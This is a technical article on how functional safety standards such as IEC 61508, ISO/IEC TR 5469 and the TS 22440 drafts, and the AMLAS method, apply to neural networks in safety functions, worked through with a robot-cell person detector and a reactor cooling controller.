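A robot builder might test its person detector on 100,000 images of people and find that it misses ten. The resulting rate, 10⁻⁴, can't simply be entered as the detector's failure probability, because the misses are not random. If each of the camera's 25 pictures a second were an independent chance to fail, the probability of missing someone for a whole second would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a model that misses a kneeling worker in one picture will probably miss the same worker in the next, because the cause is still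 there. A neural network's failures therefore fit the definition of systematic failure well, but the process for preventing such failures is much less suited to neural networks.

### From the requirement to the finished software

Part 3 prescribes a sequence of steps, and engineers check the result of each against the steps before it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, lists requirements, architecture, detailed design, code, module tests, integration and validation. Traceability between these steps lets an engineer find the code and tests for any requirement, and the requirement that justifies any piece of code.

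The reactor's trip might be required to close the feed valve within two seconds when the vessel reaches 90 °C, and to treat a missing reading as a high one. The detector might be required to recognise every person within three metres of the arm, but someone then has to define a person in terms of pixels. TR 5469 gives the example of a pedestrian in a wheelchair, whom a specification could easily leave out. Training data take the place of a detailed specification, so the model has no individual statements to trace.

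Part of the requirement can still be written down. IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, which cover protective sensors, break person detection into measurable functions. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. The builder can specify distance, delay and lighting this way, but not every appearance a person may have.

At the design stage, engineers divide conventional software into modules so that they can check each protective measure separately. A neural network doesn't divide this way. For example, adding images of kneeling workers to the training data may make the retrained model worse at recognising people behind pallets. TR 5469 suggests replacing the usual limits on module size with limits on the number of parameters, connections or layers. These limits may make a network easier to analyse, but they don't separate its behaviours.

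Two engineers can review the trip's code in an afternoon. They can also review the program that runs the detector, since it is ordinary libraries and perhaps a few hundred lines of new code. But the detector's behaviour comes mostly from its five million parameters, and the engineers would learn almost nothing by reading them.

The training software is also difficult to check. Like a compiler, it produces part of the finished product. Engineers can check a compiler by comparing the machine code with the source code, but no source text states what a trained model's parameters should be.

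Module tests normally include a measure of coverage, such as the share of program statements the tests execute. For the trip, an unexecuted statement may point to a missing test, such as one for a broken thermometer. In a typical image network, every picture passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a test with a single picture can reach 100% statement coverage.

Integration fits the network better, because engineers can test how it works with the camera, processor and stop circuit much as they would test any other software. They need to test the version that will run in the plant, because developers often round a network's parameters to fewer digits to make it run faster on a small computer, and this can change its outputs.

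In validation, engineers compare the finished system with the safety requirements, so any gap in the requirements carries over into this step. The word has a different meaning in machine learning, where, according to TR 5469, it refers to checking during training whether a model has converged. So when a supplier advertises 99% validation accuracy, that does not mean it has validated a safety function in the sense of IEC 61508.

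### A frozen network is deterministic

Engineers often object that neural networks are non-deterministic, and Gofore discusses machine learning under that heading. For a frozen network the description is usually wrong. A small one might calculate its output y from its inputs x as

y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the matrices W and the vectors b hold the parameters. Nothing in this formula is random. The same inputs give the same output today and in five years.

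Trained models are usually deterministic, but there are exceptions. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and because it rounds each intermediate result, the sums can differ in their last digits. This matters only when a result lies almost exactly on a threshold, and developers can often prevent it by fixing the order. Reinforcement learning also uses random actions to explore during training, and if an engineer forgets to switch them off before installation, the controller will be non-deterministic.

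Randomness is not the main problem with a trained model. A supplier could run the same 10,000 images through the model twice and show identical results, but that would prove only that it makes the same mistakes each time.

Predicting the detector's behaviour between test points is a harder problem. The trip's logic contains one comparison, so tests at 89.9, 90.0 and 90.1 °C, together with a few sensor faults, cover it well. Engineers can read the code, so they know that nothing changes between 40 and 80 °C. They have no comparable knowledge of the detector. A 100 by 100 pixel grey image with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, and a correct answer on one is weak evidence of a correct answer on a slightly different one. TR 5469 describes attacks in which stickers on an object, or changes too small for a person to notice, alter a network's answer. It warns that ordinary noise and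 hardware faults may also change the answer.

The reactor's cooling controller is far easier to examine. If it has three inputs (vessel temperature, feed rate and water temperature) and no memory, engineers can test 100 values of each, or a million combinations, in about 17 minutes at 1,000 calculations per second. If they can also prove that the valve opening never changes by more than 20 percentage points per degree, and they test temperatures 0.4 degrees apart, then the opening at any temperature in between is within 4 points of the opening at the nearest tested one. They need similar limits for the other two inputs. They would then know what the controller will do, but would still have to work out whether the resulting sequence of valve positions keeps the reactor cool.

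The network also depends on its data. TR 5469 warns that a model cannot learn what is missing from the data and learns imperfectly what is there, and that wrong labels are a primary cause of errors. A reviewer can look for programmers' mistakes in conventional code by reading the code, but to find a gap in the training images, the reviewer has to compare the images with the factory.

### Timing and continuing learners

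A neural network's timing is often predictable, because a fixed network performs the same number of calculations for every input, while conventional code may take a much longer path in rare cases. TR 5469 treats guaranteed cycle times and worst-case timing analysis as applicable to AI.

The software around the network needs more attention. A detector typically produces many overlapping boxes around possible people, and conventional code then merges them. This step takes longer when more people are in the cell, because there are more boxes to merge. Sharing the processor with other programs can also cause delays. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on the total time from camera to stop signal. Measurements alone don't provide one, since the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles may not be the slowest possible.

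A model that keeps learning during operation is also deterministic in a narrow sense, because the same starting parameters and the same history of readings lead to the same output. But nobody can test the model on that history before it happens.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, describes an MD-11 aircraft in which a neural network translated ordinary control inputs into differences in engine thrust. Engineers trained the network beforehand, and it continued to adapt in flight. A buyer told that a network was "trained before use" therefore still has to ask whether its parameters can change during use.

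### The 2010 technique table

Annex A of Part 3 lists techniques for each development step and grades them for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A company that wants to use a "not recommended" technique has to explain why in its safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. Many people treat this grade as a ban.

The table on software architecture has a row titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It concerns software that responds to faults, for example by reconstructing a failed thermometer's reading from other sensors so that the process can continue. A person detector does not do this. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the row more broadly, as advice against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, on the grounds that AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test.

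*AI at work* (2021) notes that IEC 61508 grades AI-based fault correction as neutral at SIL 1. Part 7 even describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. From SIL 2 upward, the standard grades the technique as not recommended.

The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades. The term traditionally refers to a system that rearranges itself while running, for example by moving tasks away from a failed processor. TR 5469 also applies it to a robot that changes its network's weights as it learns, and distinguishes this from regular updates under a managed process. On that interpretation, the 2010 edition discourages models that keep learning in operation at SIL 2 and above, but has no row that discourages models with fixed weights.

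The main obstacle for the frozen detector is the rest of Annex A, with its tables on specification, coding rules, reviews and test coverage. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* concludes that such tables are insufficient for AI because it needs such different measures for avoiding, removing and tolerating faults. Deleting the row on artificial intelligence would not help, since the builder would still lack a recognised way to meet the remaining requirements. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* considers the automotive standard ISO 26262 the only safety standard that allows AI, because it does not mention AI. But ISO 26262 does not give developers a method either.

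### Classes and levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts AI by whether engineers can justify the technology and by what it does in the system, which is more useful than covering AI in a single row.

The technology falls into one of three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
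- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods suffice.

The class depends on what engineers can demonstrate about a component, so being a neural network does not by itself determine it. A straight line fitted to bearing temperatures can be in class I because it has only two coefficients to check. One product can also contain components in different classes. TR 5469 places the libraries that run a network in class I and expects the deep learning model to be in class II or III.

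The *usage level* describes the role. The examples in this table come mainly from the reactor and the robot cell.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automated decisions possible | Person detector |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | Learned diagnosis that warns of a sticking shutdown valve |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | Model that generates the trip's logic |
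| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the resulting function | Model that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Reactor's cooling controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Pure energy scheduler |

The reactor controller fits level C rather than level D, even though the trip has its own thermometer and logic. TR 5469's example for level C is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and the learned controller did this when it raised the trip's target from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The controller is probably in class II, although a small one without memory might be in class I if engineers can analyse its parameters fully.

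The person detector is at level A1. TR 5469 describes a closely similar case, a mobile warehouse robot in which a neural network turns camera images into a depth image and conventional software stops the robot when something is too close. TR 5469 places this network at level A1 and in class II.

For class II, developers first choose desirable properties, such as robustness, for each of three stages: gathering data, training and producing outputs. They then find methods that support each property and set acceptance criteria. The worked example for the warehouse robot covers only one property, verifiability. It calls for measures of performance on pixels, images and sequences, and for a stopping point chosen in advance, but gives no values for any of them. According to the text, the same analysis applies to the other properties. The example shows that a developer can draw up a plan for a class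 II system, but not that the resulting network would be safe enough.

A parallel automotive example is more specific about how to label data. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10%. The robot builder could copy this procedure directly.

The classification table allows only offline learning at levels A1 to C, and permits learning in operation at level D. A model that keeps learning while it controls the reactor's cooling is at level C, so the table does not allow it. Elsewhere, TR 5469 recommends only very careful consideration before using systems that learn in operation at levels A to C. A technical report cannot forbid anything, but an assessor would have good reason to follow the table, which is stricter.

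Suppliers could also misuse the report's annex on IEC 61508-3. It describes many techniques as applicable to AI, including traceability and black-box testing, but it covers class I elements. A supplier that cites it for a class II detector is relying on conclusions about the software underneath the model. Some of the annex's entries are also weak. One rejects stateless design for AI without giving a reason, although a frozen network that processes each image separately keeps no state.

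### The ISO/IEC TS 22440 drafts

TR 5469 sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will set them. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is drafting it, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body BSI.

Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC intends Part 1 to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The person detector is in the first category. The reactor's trip is in the second, so it could face new requirements even though it contains no AI.

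Work on Part 1 began no later than 6 May 2024, when ISO/IEC registered it as a new project. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A committee draft is an early version on which national experts comment, and a technical specification normally needs another vote before publication.

### How the third edition uses the classes

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". In the 2025 draft of Part 1, published for comment as BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The draft does not mention class III in that provision. According to a note, engineers can apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class.

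The draft of Part 3, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, states that the standard applies to class I and then, after a semicolon, names classes II and III without another verb. Read literally, this includes all three classes. But the words "does not apply to" may be missing, which would exclude both class II and class III. Neither reading matches Part 1.

In a smaller mismatch, the draft of Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes, while Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Clause 3.2.17 in the draft of Part 4 covers checking the output of software tools, so Part 1 was probably off by one clause. The wording on class III in Part 3 may be a similar slip, so a supplier should not base a claim on that wording.

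IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, and the project entries record no result. National committees accept or reject a final draft as it stands, so if they have accepted it, any remaining mismatch will be in the published standard.

The summaries of the final drafts suggest a modest change. For Part 1, IEC (2026) lists a clarification of scope on AI, human factors and security, with the related requirements limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. It also lists a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component achieves. For Part 3, IEC (2026) does not list AI among the significant changes, so it is unclear what happens to the old rows on fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, both of which TR 5469 described as under review.

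The Part 3 summary mentions guidance on "data driven systems". The corresponding annex in the 2025 draft covers systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a standard controller with a table of limits for each plant, and not models trained on data.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. Anton Alexeev, writing for Gofore, also expects the main parts in 2027, with some provision for AI but little detail. He suggests that AI is not yet reliable enough, and says that how much testing it needs is still an open question.

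### If TS 22440 arrives late

The third edition could easily come out before TS 22440. If the third edition's final wording matches the 2025 draft of Part 1, companies could then use the edition for class I software, but a company with a class II detector could not honestly claim full conformity, because it would have to meet additional requirements that did not yet exist.

The builder could still apply the new edition of IEC 61508 to the camera's computer, the libraries and the stop circuit, use TR 5469 and the TS 22440 drafts as guidance for the model, and ask an assessor for an opinion that states these limits. Buyers should read any resulting certificate closely. Since the SIL concept can apply to hardware running any class of software, a supplier could obtain a genuine SIL 2 assessment for the computer inside its camera, and a buyer who sees "SIL 2" on the brochure may assume that the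 detector also recognises people with SIL 2 reliability.

The late arrival would also affect projects already under way. The draft refers to TS 22440 without a date, and an undated reference normally means the latest edition. The requirements could therefore take effect within IEC 61508 as soon as TS 22440 appears, without a new vote on IEC 61508. A builder can rerun tests at that point, but it may be unable to reconstruct who labelled an image two years earlier or why the team discarded a batch of data, so it should keep those records from the start.

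Despite the gap, it makes sense to put the AI requirements in a separate technical specification, because a specification is easier to revise than IEC 61508, which will have gone more than sixteen years without a new edition. If a method moves some networks from class III to class II, the specification can be updated without waiting for the next edition of the whole standard.

### ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061

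Machine builders more often work with ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 than with IEC 61508. *AI at work* describes both as derived from IEC 61508. IEC 62061 uses SILs, while ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a to e. Level d and SIL 2 cover the same range of dangerous hardware failures per hour.

Both standards require a shorter version of the same software process, from a written specification through design and coding to tests. The shorter process helps most when an engineer assembles a program from tested blocks in a restricted language, as for a light curtain that stops a press. For the most demanding embedded software, both refer builders to IEC 61508-3. A trained detector therefore faces the same obstacles under all three standards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* says IEC 62061 is as rigid towards AI as IEC 61508-3. IEC (2026) published a second amendment to IEC 62061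 on 20 March, so builders should work from the consolidated text.

The builder of the robot cell can apply ISO 13849-1 to the laser scanner's connections, the speed limit and the stop circuit, and can calculate the failure rate of the camera's electronics. For the trained model, the builder and the assessor have to agree on what evidence would be enough.

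## Gathering evidence for a model that itself performs a safety function

A robot builder who wants the arm to keep its speed near trolleys has to show that the camera model recognises people. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a six-stage method for this, from defining the model's job to installing it. At each stage the team produces evidence and the part of a written argument that uses it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the pedestrian detector in a car's automatic braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence. The method suits a frozen detector because it concentrates on models that engineers train offline from labelled examples. It doesn't supply a risk target, so the builder has to take one from the hazard analysis.

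### The operating domain, the data and the training records

The builder starts by writing down the conditions in which the detector has to work, called its *operating domain*. For the robot cell, this might cover adults who stand, walk, kneel or lie within three metres of the arm, in lighting from 200 to 2,000 lux and in any clothing the company issues. This is easier in a factory than on a road, because the camera stays in one place and the company controls who comes in. The builder also has to decide what happens outside the domain, such as running the arm slowly whenever the light falls below 200 lux.

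Engineers then have to turn the safety requirement into something they can measure in the model's output. One example in AMLAS requires the model to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. That would be a poor requirement for the robot cell, because if 99% of the images show an empty cell, a model that always reports "empty" is 99% accurate. A better requirement would count approaches. When a person comes within three metres, the model must report them within 0.2 seconds, and it may miss no more than a stated share of approaches.

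AMLAS groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant images for the robot cell come from a camera with the same lens and at the same height as the one installed there. The number of images needed for completeness grows quickly. Six postures, five kinds of clothing, four lighting conditions and four degrees of concealment make 480 combinations, or 24,000 images at 50 per combination. If only 20 people posed for all of them, the images are weak evidence of how the model will perform on anyone else.

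Hawkins and colleagues illustrate unbalanced data with a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. On label accuracy, they cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion rather than by majority vote. A builder who finds a high error rate should therefore check the labels before concluding that the network is at fault.

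The training records should let an assessor trace the installed parameters back to the data, code, settings and random seeds that produced them. They should also list the models that the team trained and rejected. Suppose the team trains 50 versions, each of which misses 1% of people, and tests each on the same 1,000 images of people. A version misses ten on average, but if the results vary by chance, the luckiest version will typically miss about four. If the team picks that version, it will report a miss rate of 0.4%, although the true rate is 1%.

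AMLAS requires a separate verification set that the developers never see. The builder should split the data by worker and by day, because two pictures of the same person taken a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the verification set, the model will look better than it is.

### How many tests a target requires

Let p be the share of approaches on which the detector fails. It passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the builder chooses n so that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

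(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Demonstrating a PFD of 10⁻² therefore takes 300 demands without a failure. By the same reasoning, demonstrating a given PFH takes 3/PFH hours without a failure, so a PFH of 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million hours, or about 340 machine-years.

| Limit | SIL band below the limit | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| PFD 10⁻¹ | SIL 1 | 30 demands |
| PFD 10⁻² | SIL 2 | 300 demands |
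| PFD 10⁻³ | SIL 3 | 3,000 demands |
| PFH 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 34 machine-years |
| PFH 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 340 machine-years |
| PFH 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 3,400 machine-years |

Passing such a test is not enough by itself to achieve a SIL, because assessment under IEC 61508 is based on how the software was developed. A builder can still use the numbers to see which claims testing could ever support.

The robot cell operates in high-demand mode, so the hourly figures apply. If people approach the arm ten times an hour and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, a PFH of 10⁻⁶ allows one miss in ten million approaches. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million approaches without a miss. A test team staging one approach every ten seconds, day and night, would need nine and a half years.

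A detector also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. With a true PFD of 5×10⁻³, twice as good as a target of 10⁻², it passes all 300 tests only 22% of the time. At 10⁻³ it passes 74% of the time. If one failure occurs, the builder can continue to about 474 tests and still support the claim, provided the plan allowed for this and nobody changes the model. Retraining the model to fix the failure resets the count to zero.

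*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already calibrated a system to pass this kind of test. This is easy with a person detector, because at a low enough confidence threshold it reports a person in every image. It then never misses anyone, but the arm never runs at full speed. The test plan should therefore fix the threshold in advance and also limit false alarms.

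### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions match real operation and the software stays the same. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that, to match real operation, testers must generate each case at random, with the same probability it has in service. Tests in which three engineers in clean overalls stage the approaches do not meet this requirement.

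Even random sampling can fail to reveal a serious weakness. Suppose kneeling workers make up 1% of approaches, and the detector misses all of them but no one else. Its PFD is exactly 10⁻², and it has a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests because the sample may not include anyone kneeling. Even a correct claim of 10⁻² would be of little use to a technician who kneels beside the arm for much of the day. To give kneeling workers the same protection as others, the builder needs to test 300 kneeling approaches in addition to the random ones.

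In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Aircraft systems may have a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and showing that a system meets it would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. Running several independently written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take a comparable amount of testing.

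Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If an assessor begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a year without a failure gives only even odds of a second failure-free year, unless the assessor has other evidence.

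Their argument is decisive against claims of 10⁻⁹, but the targets for SIL 1 and SIL 2 are easier to reach. A company with 750 robot cells, each running 4,000 hours a year, collects 3 million hours of operation annually. It could run the model in *shadow deployment*, where the model records its answers while an established system, such as a laser scanner, protects people. AMLAS lists this as a form of integration testing. Someone would still have to find the model's misses, for instance by reviewing each moment when the scanner detected something and the model reported an empty cell.

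### Using evidence from before the test

An assessor who already has reason to trust the detector may need fewer tests. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor states beforehand how probable each failure rate is, and the test results then change those probabilities. In a simplified case, the detector is either good, with a PFD of 10⁻³, or bad, with a PFD of 10⁻². If g is the initial probability that it is good, then after n tests without a failure the probability that it is bad is

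(1 − g) · 0.99ⁿ / [(1 − g) · 0.99ⁿ + g · 0.999ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the model needs 326 tests to become 95% confident. The number falls to 173 for an assessor who starts at 80%, 83 at 90%, and zero at 95%.

Critics object to this sensitivity because the initial probability replaces most of the testing, and two competent assessors may disagree about it. With conventional software, assessors can draw on long experience of how reviewed and traced code performs. No comparable record links, say, 24,000 well-labelled images to a particular miss rate. Good data and careful training are reasons for confidence, but nobody yet knows how to convert them into a probability such as 80%.

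Salako and Zhao (2022) raise a different objection in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Using a nuclear power plant's protection system as their example, they show that assuming independent tests can make a Bayesian assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high PFD may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. If a builder's 300 approaches consist of 30 scenes repeated ten times with small variations, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which supports a PFD of only 10⁻¹. Salako and Zhao propose including the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound.

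### Why a miss rate cannot be multiplied across frames

Successive video frames are not independent tests, but they are especially easy to mistake for them, because a camera that takes 25 pictures a second seems to provide 90,000 tests an hour. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of frames. A supplier who treats the frames as independent might argue that the arm could hit someone only if the detector misses them in five frames in a row, and that the probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

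But the cause of a miss usually persists from one frame to the next, so the misses are correlated. Let m be the miss rate per frame, and c the probability that a miss follows a miss. The probability of k misses in a row, starting from a given frame, is

m · cᵏ⁻¹

| Frames missed in a row | If frames were independent | With c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 (0.2 seconds) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.66% |
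| 25 (1 second) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.08% |

If c is 0.9, the probability of five misses in a row is about one in 150, which is 66 million times the supplier's figure. The 0.9 is only an illustration. c varies from person to person and is close to 1 for a worker whom the model does not recognise at all. The builder can estimate c from recorded video, but it is simpler to count each approach as one test, however many frames it contains.

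Voting across frames has the same weakness. In an AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is required to be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every frame, so the system follows the majority of several frames. If a detector is wrong on 20% of frames and its errors are independent across frames, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong about 6% of the time, but if the errors are the same in all five, the error rate stays at 20%.

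### What formal verification can prove

*Formal verification* checks a property for every input in a region, whereas a test checks a single input. A typical tool bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network to check whether the final output could violate the property. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit.

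Research groups compare their neural network verification tools in an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team behind the winning tool reports a new technique that can cut the run time for proofs about the stability of learned controllers by more than half. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools.

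Verification tools can now readily check small control networks. One set of 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, gives aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Three tools proved or disproved all 186 properties within 116 seconds per property, although some had originally taken days. Three tools also solved all 12 problems about safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, within a total limit of 0.3 hours. The networks in these problems had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the properties had to hold everywhere in a bounded state space.

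The reactor's cooling controller, with three inputs, is of a similar size. But a proof about the network alone shows only which valve positions it can command. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analyse the controller together with equations for the equipment it controls, and calculate every state that the two can reach. Their tool certified six of the eight benchmark properties that hold, on a single workstation:

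| Task | Hidden layers | Time steps covered | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Stabilising a cart | 3 of 100 | 20 | 0.7 s |
| Controlling a rigid body's attitude | 3 of 64 | 30 | 3.5 s |
| Steering a simple vehicle | 1 of 500 | 50 | 79.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2 of 64 | 30 | 105.5 s |
| The same task, standard training | 2 of 64 | 30 | 865.1 s |

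The last two rows suggest that developers can make proofs easier by how they train the network. With the same architecture, the proof for the robustly trained network took an eighth of the time. No tool in the comparison settled the other two properties, one for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and one for a docking spacecraft with only four.

These proofs cover a limited number of steps. For the car, 50 steps are five seconds, and for a reactor with one step per minute they would be less than an hour of a batch. The proofs also do not cover what happens between steps, or a plant whose behavior has drifted from the equations that describe it.

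For the person detector, the difficulty is stating what to prove. No formula describes everything a person can look like, so tools usually prove that small changes to a particular picture do not change the answer. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 160 of 200 such problems in at most 100 seconds each, finding 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. The best tools also solved 99 of 100 problems involving an indoor robot's camera. But the camera movements in that set were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a passing forklift could shake the robot cell's camera more than that. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can infer little about how the network performs in rain from knowing that small changes in pixel values do not change its answer.

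Researchers can get closer to real conditions by putting a second network in front of the first. In an additional experiment with an automatic car brake, Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a network that generates an image for a given distance to the obstacle. The tool can then analyze distances instead of millions of possible pixel values. A proof applies to the real camera only as far as the generated images resemble real ones, which somebody has to test.

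An assessor also has to trust the verification tool. In a competition between such tools, the organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They counted none from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check. Who or what wrote the tool would then matter less.

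### Run-time checks

The evidence so far applies only inside the operating domain, so the cell needs conventional checks that detect when conditions fall outside it. A light meter can detect darkness, painted marks on the floor can show that someone has knocked the camera, and a measure of image sharpness can reveal dirt on the lens. If any check fails, the arm slows down.

AMLAS also suggests comparing the inputs statistically with the training data and using the model's confidence. Both help, but neither catches every error, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. If the checks catch 70% of the situations in which the detector would miss someone, a miss rate of 1% falls to 0.3%, but the builder also needs evidence for the 70%.

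AMLAS also suggests ignoring a brief gap in detection after the model has detected a person, because people do not suddenly disappear. For example, the robot arm could stay slow for two seconds after the last detection. This would protect a worker whom the model briefly stops detecting behind a pallet, but not one it has never detected.

### One branch of an assurance case

An *assurance case*, or safety case, connects the evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough. Engineers often draw it as a tree in which each claim rests on more specific ones. Under AMLAS, one branch for the robot cell could run as follows:

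- **Top claim:** within its operating domain, the detector meets the safety requirement from the hazard analysis.
- **Supporting claim:** the requirement on the model's output correctly expresses that safety requirement, and the model meets it.
- **Performance claim:** the model misses at most one approach in 100.
- **Test evidence:** the model missed nobody in 300 approaches that the testers drew at random from the plant's normal mix.
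- **Independence:** the testers had no part in training the model, and the developers had not seen the test data.
- **Representativeness:** the test equipment and conditions match those of the cell in service.

AMLAS includes the claim about representativeness but leaves it undeveloped. For the robot cell, this claim may be the weakest point of the argument. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), reviewers examine claims by recording *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, in the safety case. One defeater here might be that all 300 approaches took place in June, when low sun cannot reach the camera through the skylight. The builder would then have to repeat the tests in winter, cover the skylight or exclude direct sunlight from the operating domain.

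Familiar arguments also need this treatment. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) cites earlier work on the pitfalls of applying conventional arguments, such as "proven in use", to autonomous systems. A supplier may truthfully say that its detector has worked in 200 other cells, but if those cells have no skylights, their record does not rule out the defeater.

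AMLAS covers only the learned component. The IET arranges its advice under ten "pillars of assurance", which include security, human factors and maintenance. The builder can use them to look for gaps, such as operators being able to switch off a well-tested detector.

### Published attempts

No public report appears to describe a learned safety function that an assessor has approved to a stated SIL or performance level. Such approvals may exist, since companies need not publish their certificates or the evidence behind them.

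*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes the closest published design to the robot cell. In a working factory, a neural network used a three-dimensional point cloud of the area around a robot's table to estimate how much of each safety zone was occupied. The robot stopped if the estimate exceeded 0.1% in the inner zone, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if it exceeded 0.1% only in the outer zone. The system intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials. The paper describes it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and excludes formal certification from its scope.

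An assessor would probably ask about the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. At a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second, a worker crosses it in about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Sensing, computing and braking must all happen within that time for the robot to be moving more slowly when the worker reaches the table.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a harder case than a robot arm, which can usually stop safely. A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone. The study therefore places the industrial safety equipment on the robot, where it communicates directly with the software that keeps the robot balanced, and adds an external fail-safe controller. It uses the established frameworks of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, but it is a feasibility study and does not reach certification.

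Carmakers have more detailed guidance. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the automotive specification on AI safety to a learned object detector, including the documents that verification should produce. A robot builder could borrow the structure but would still have to justify the result under machinery standards.

### What assessors might accept

Assessors rarely publish the criteria they would apply to a learned safety function, so their positions are visible mainly in guidance and in the services they sell.

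Some accept the evidence in principle, at least where the required reliability is low. The Danish Technological Institute offers type-examination of cameras that detect people, which suggests it thinks such cameras can pass. The IET notes that where no recognised standard exists, UK practice allows developers to argue from first principles. SIL 1 also requires the shortest trial, 34 machine-years without a failure, which is realistic for a fleet. But the hazard analysis sets the SIL, so a builder cannot choose SIL 1 just because it is easier to prove. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, normally required performance level d, which corresponds to SIL 2, and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function.

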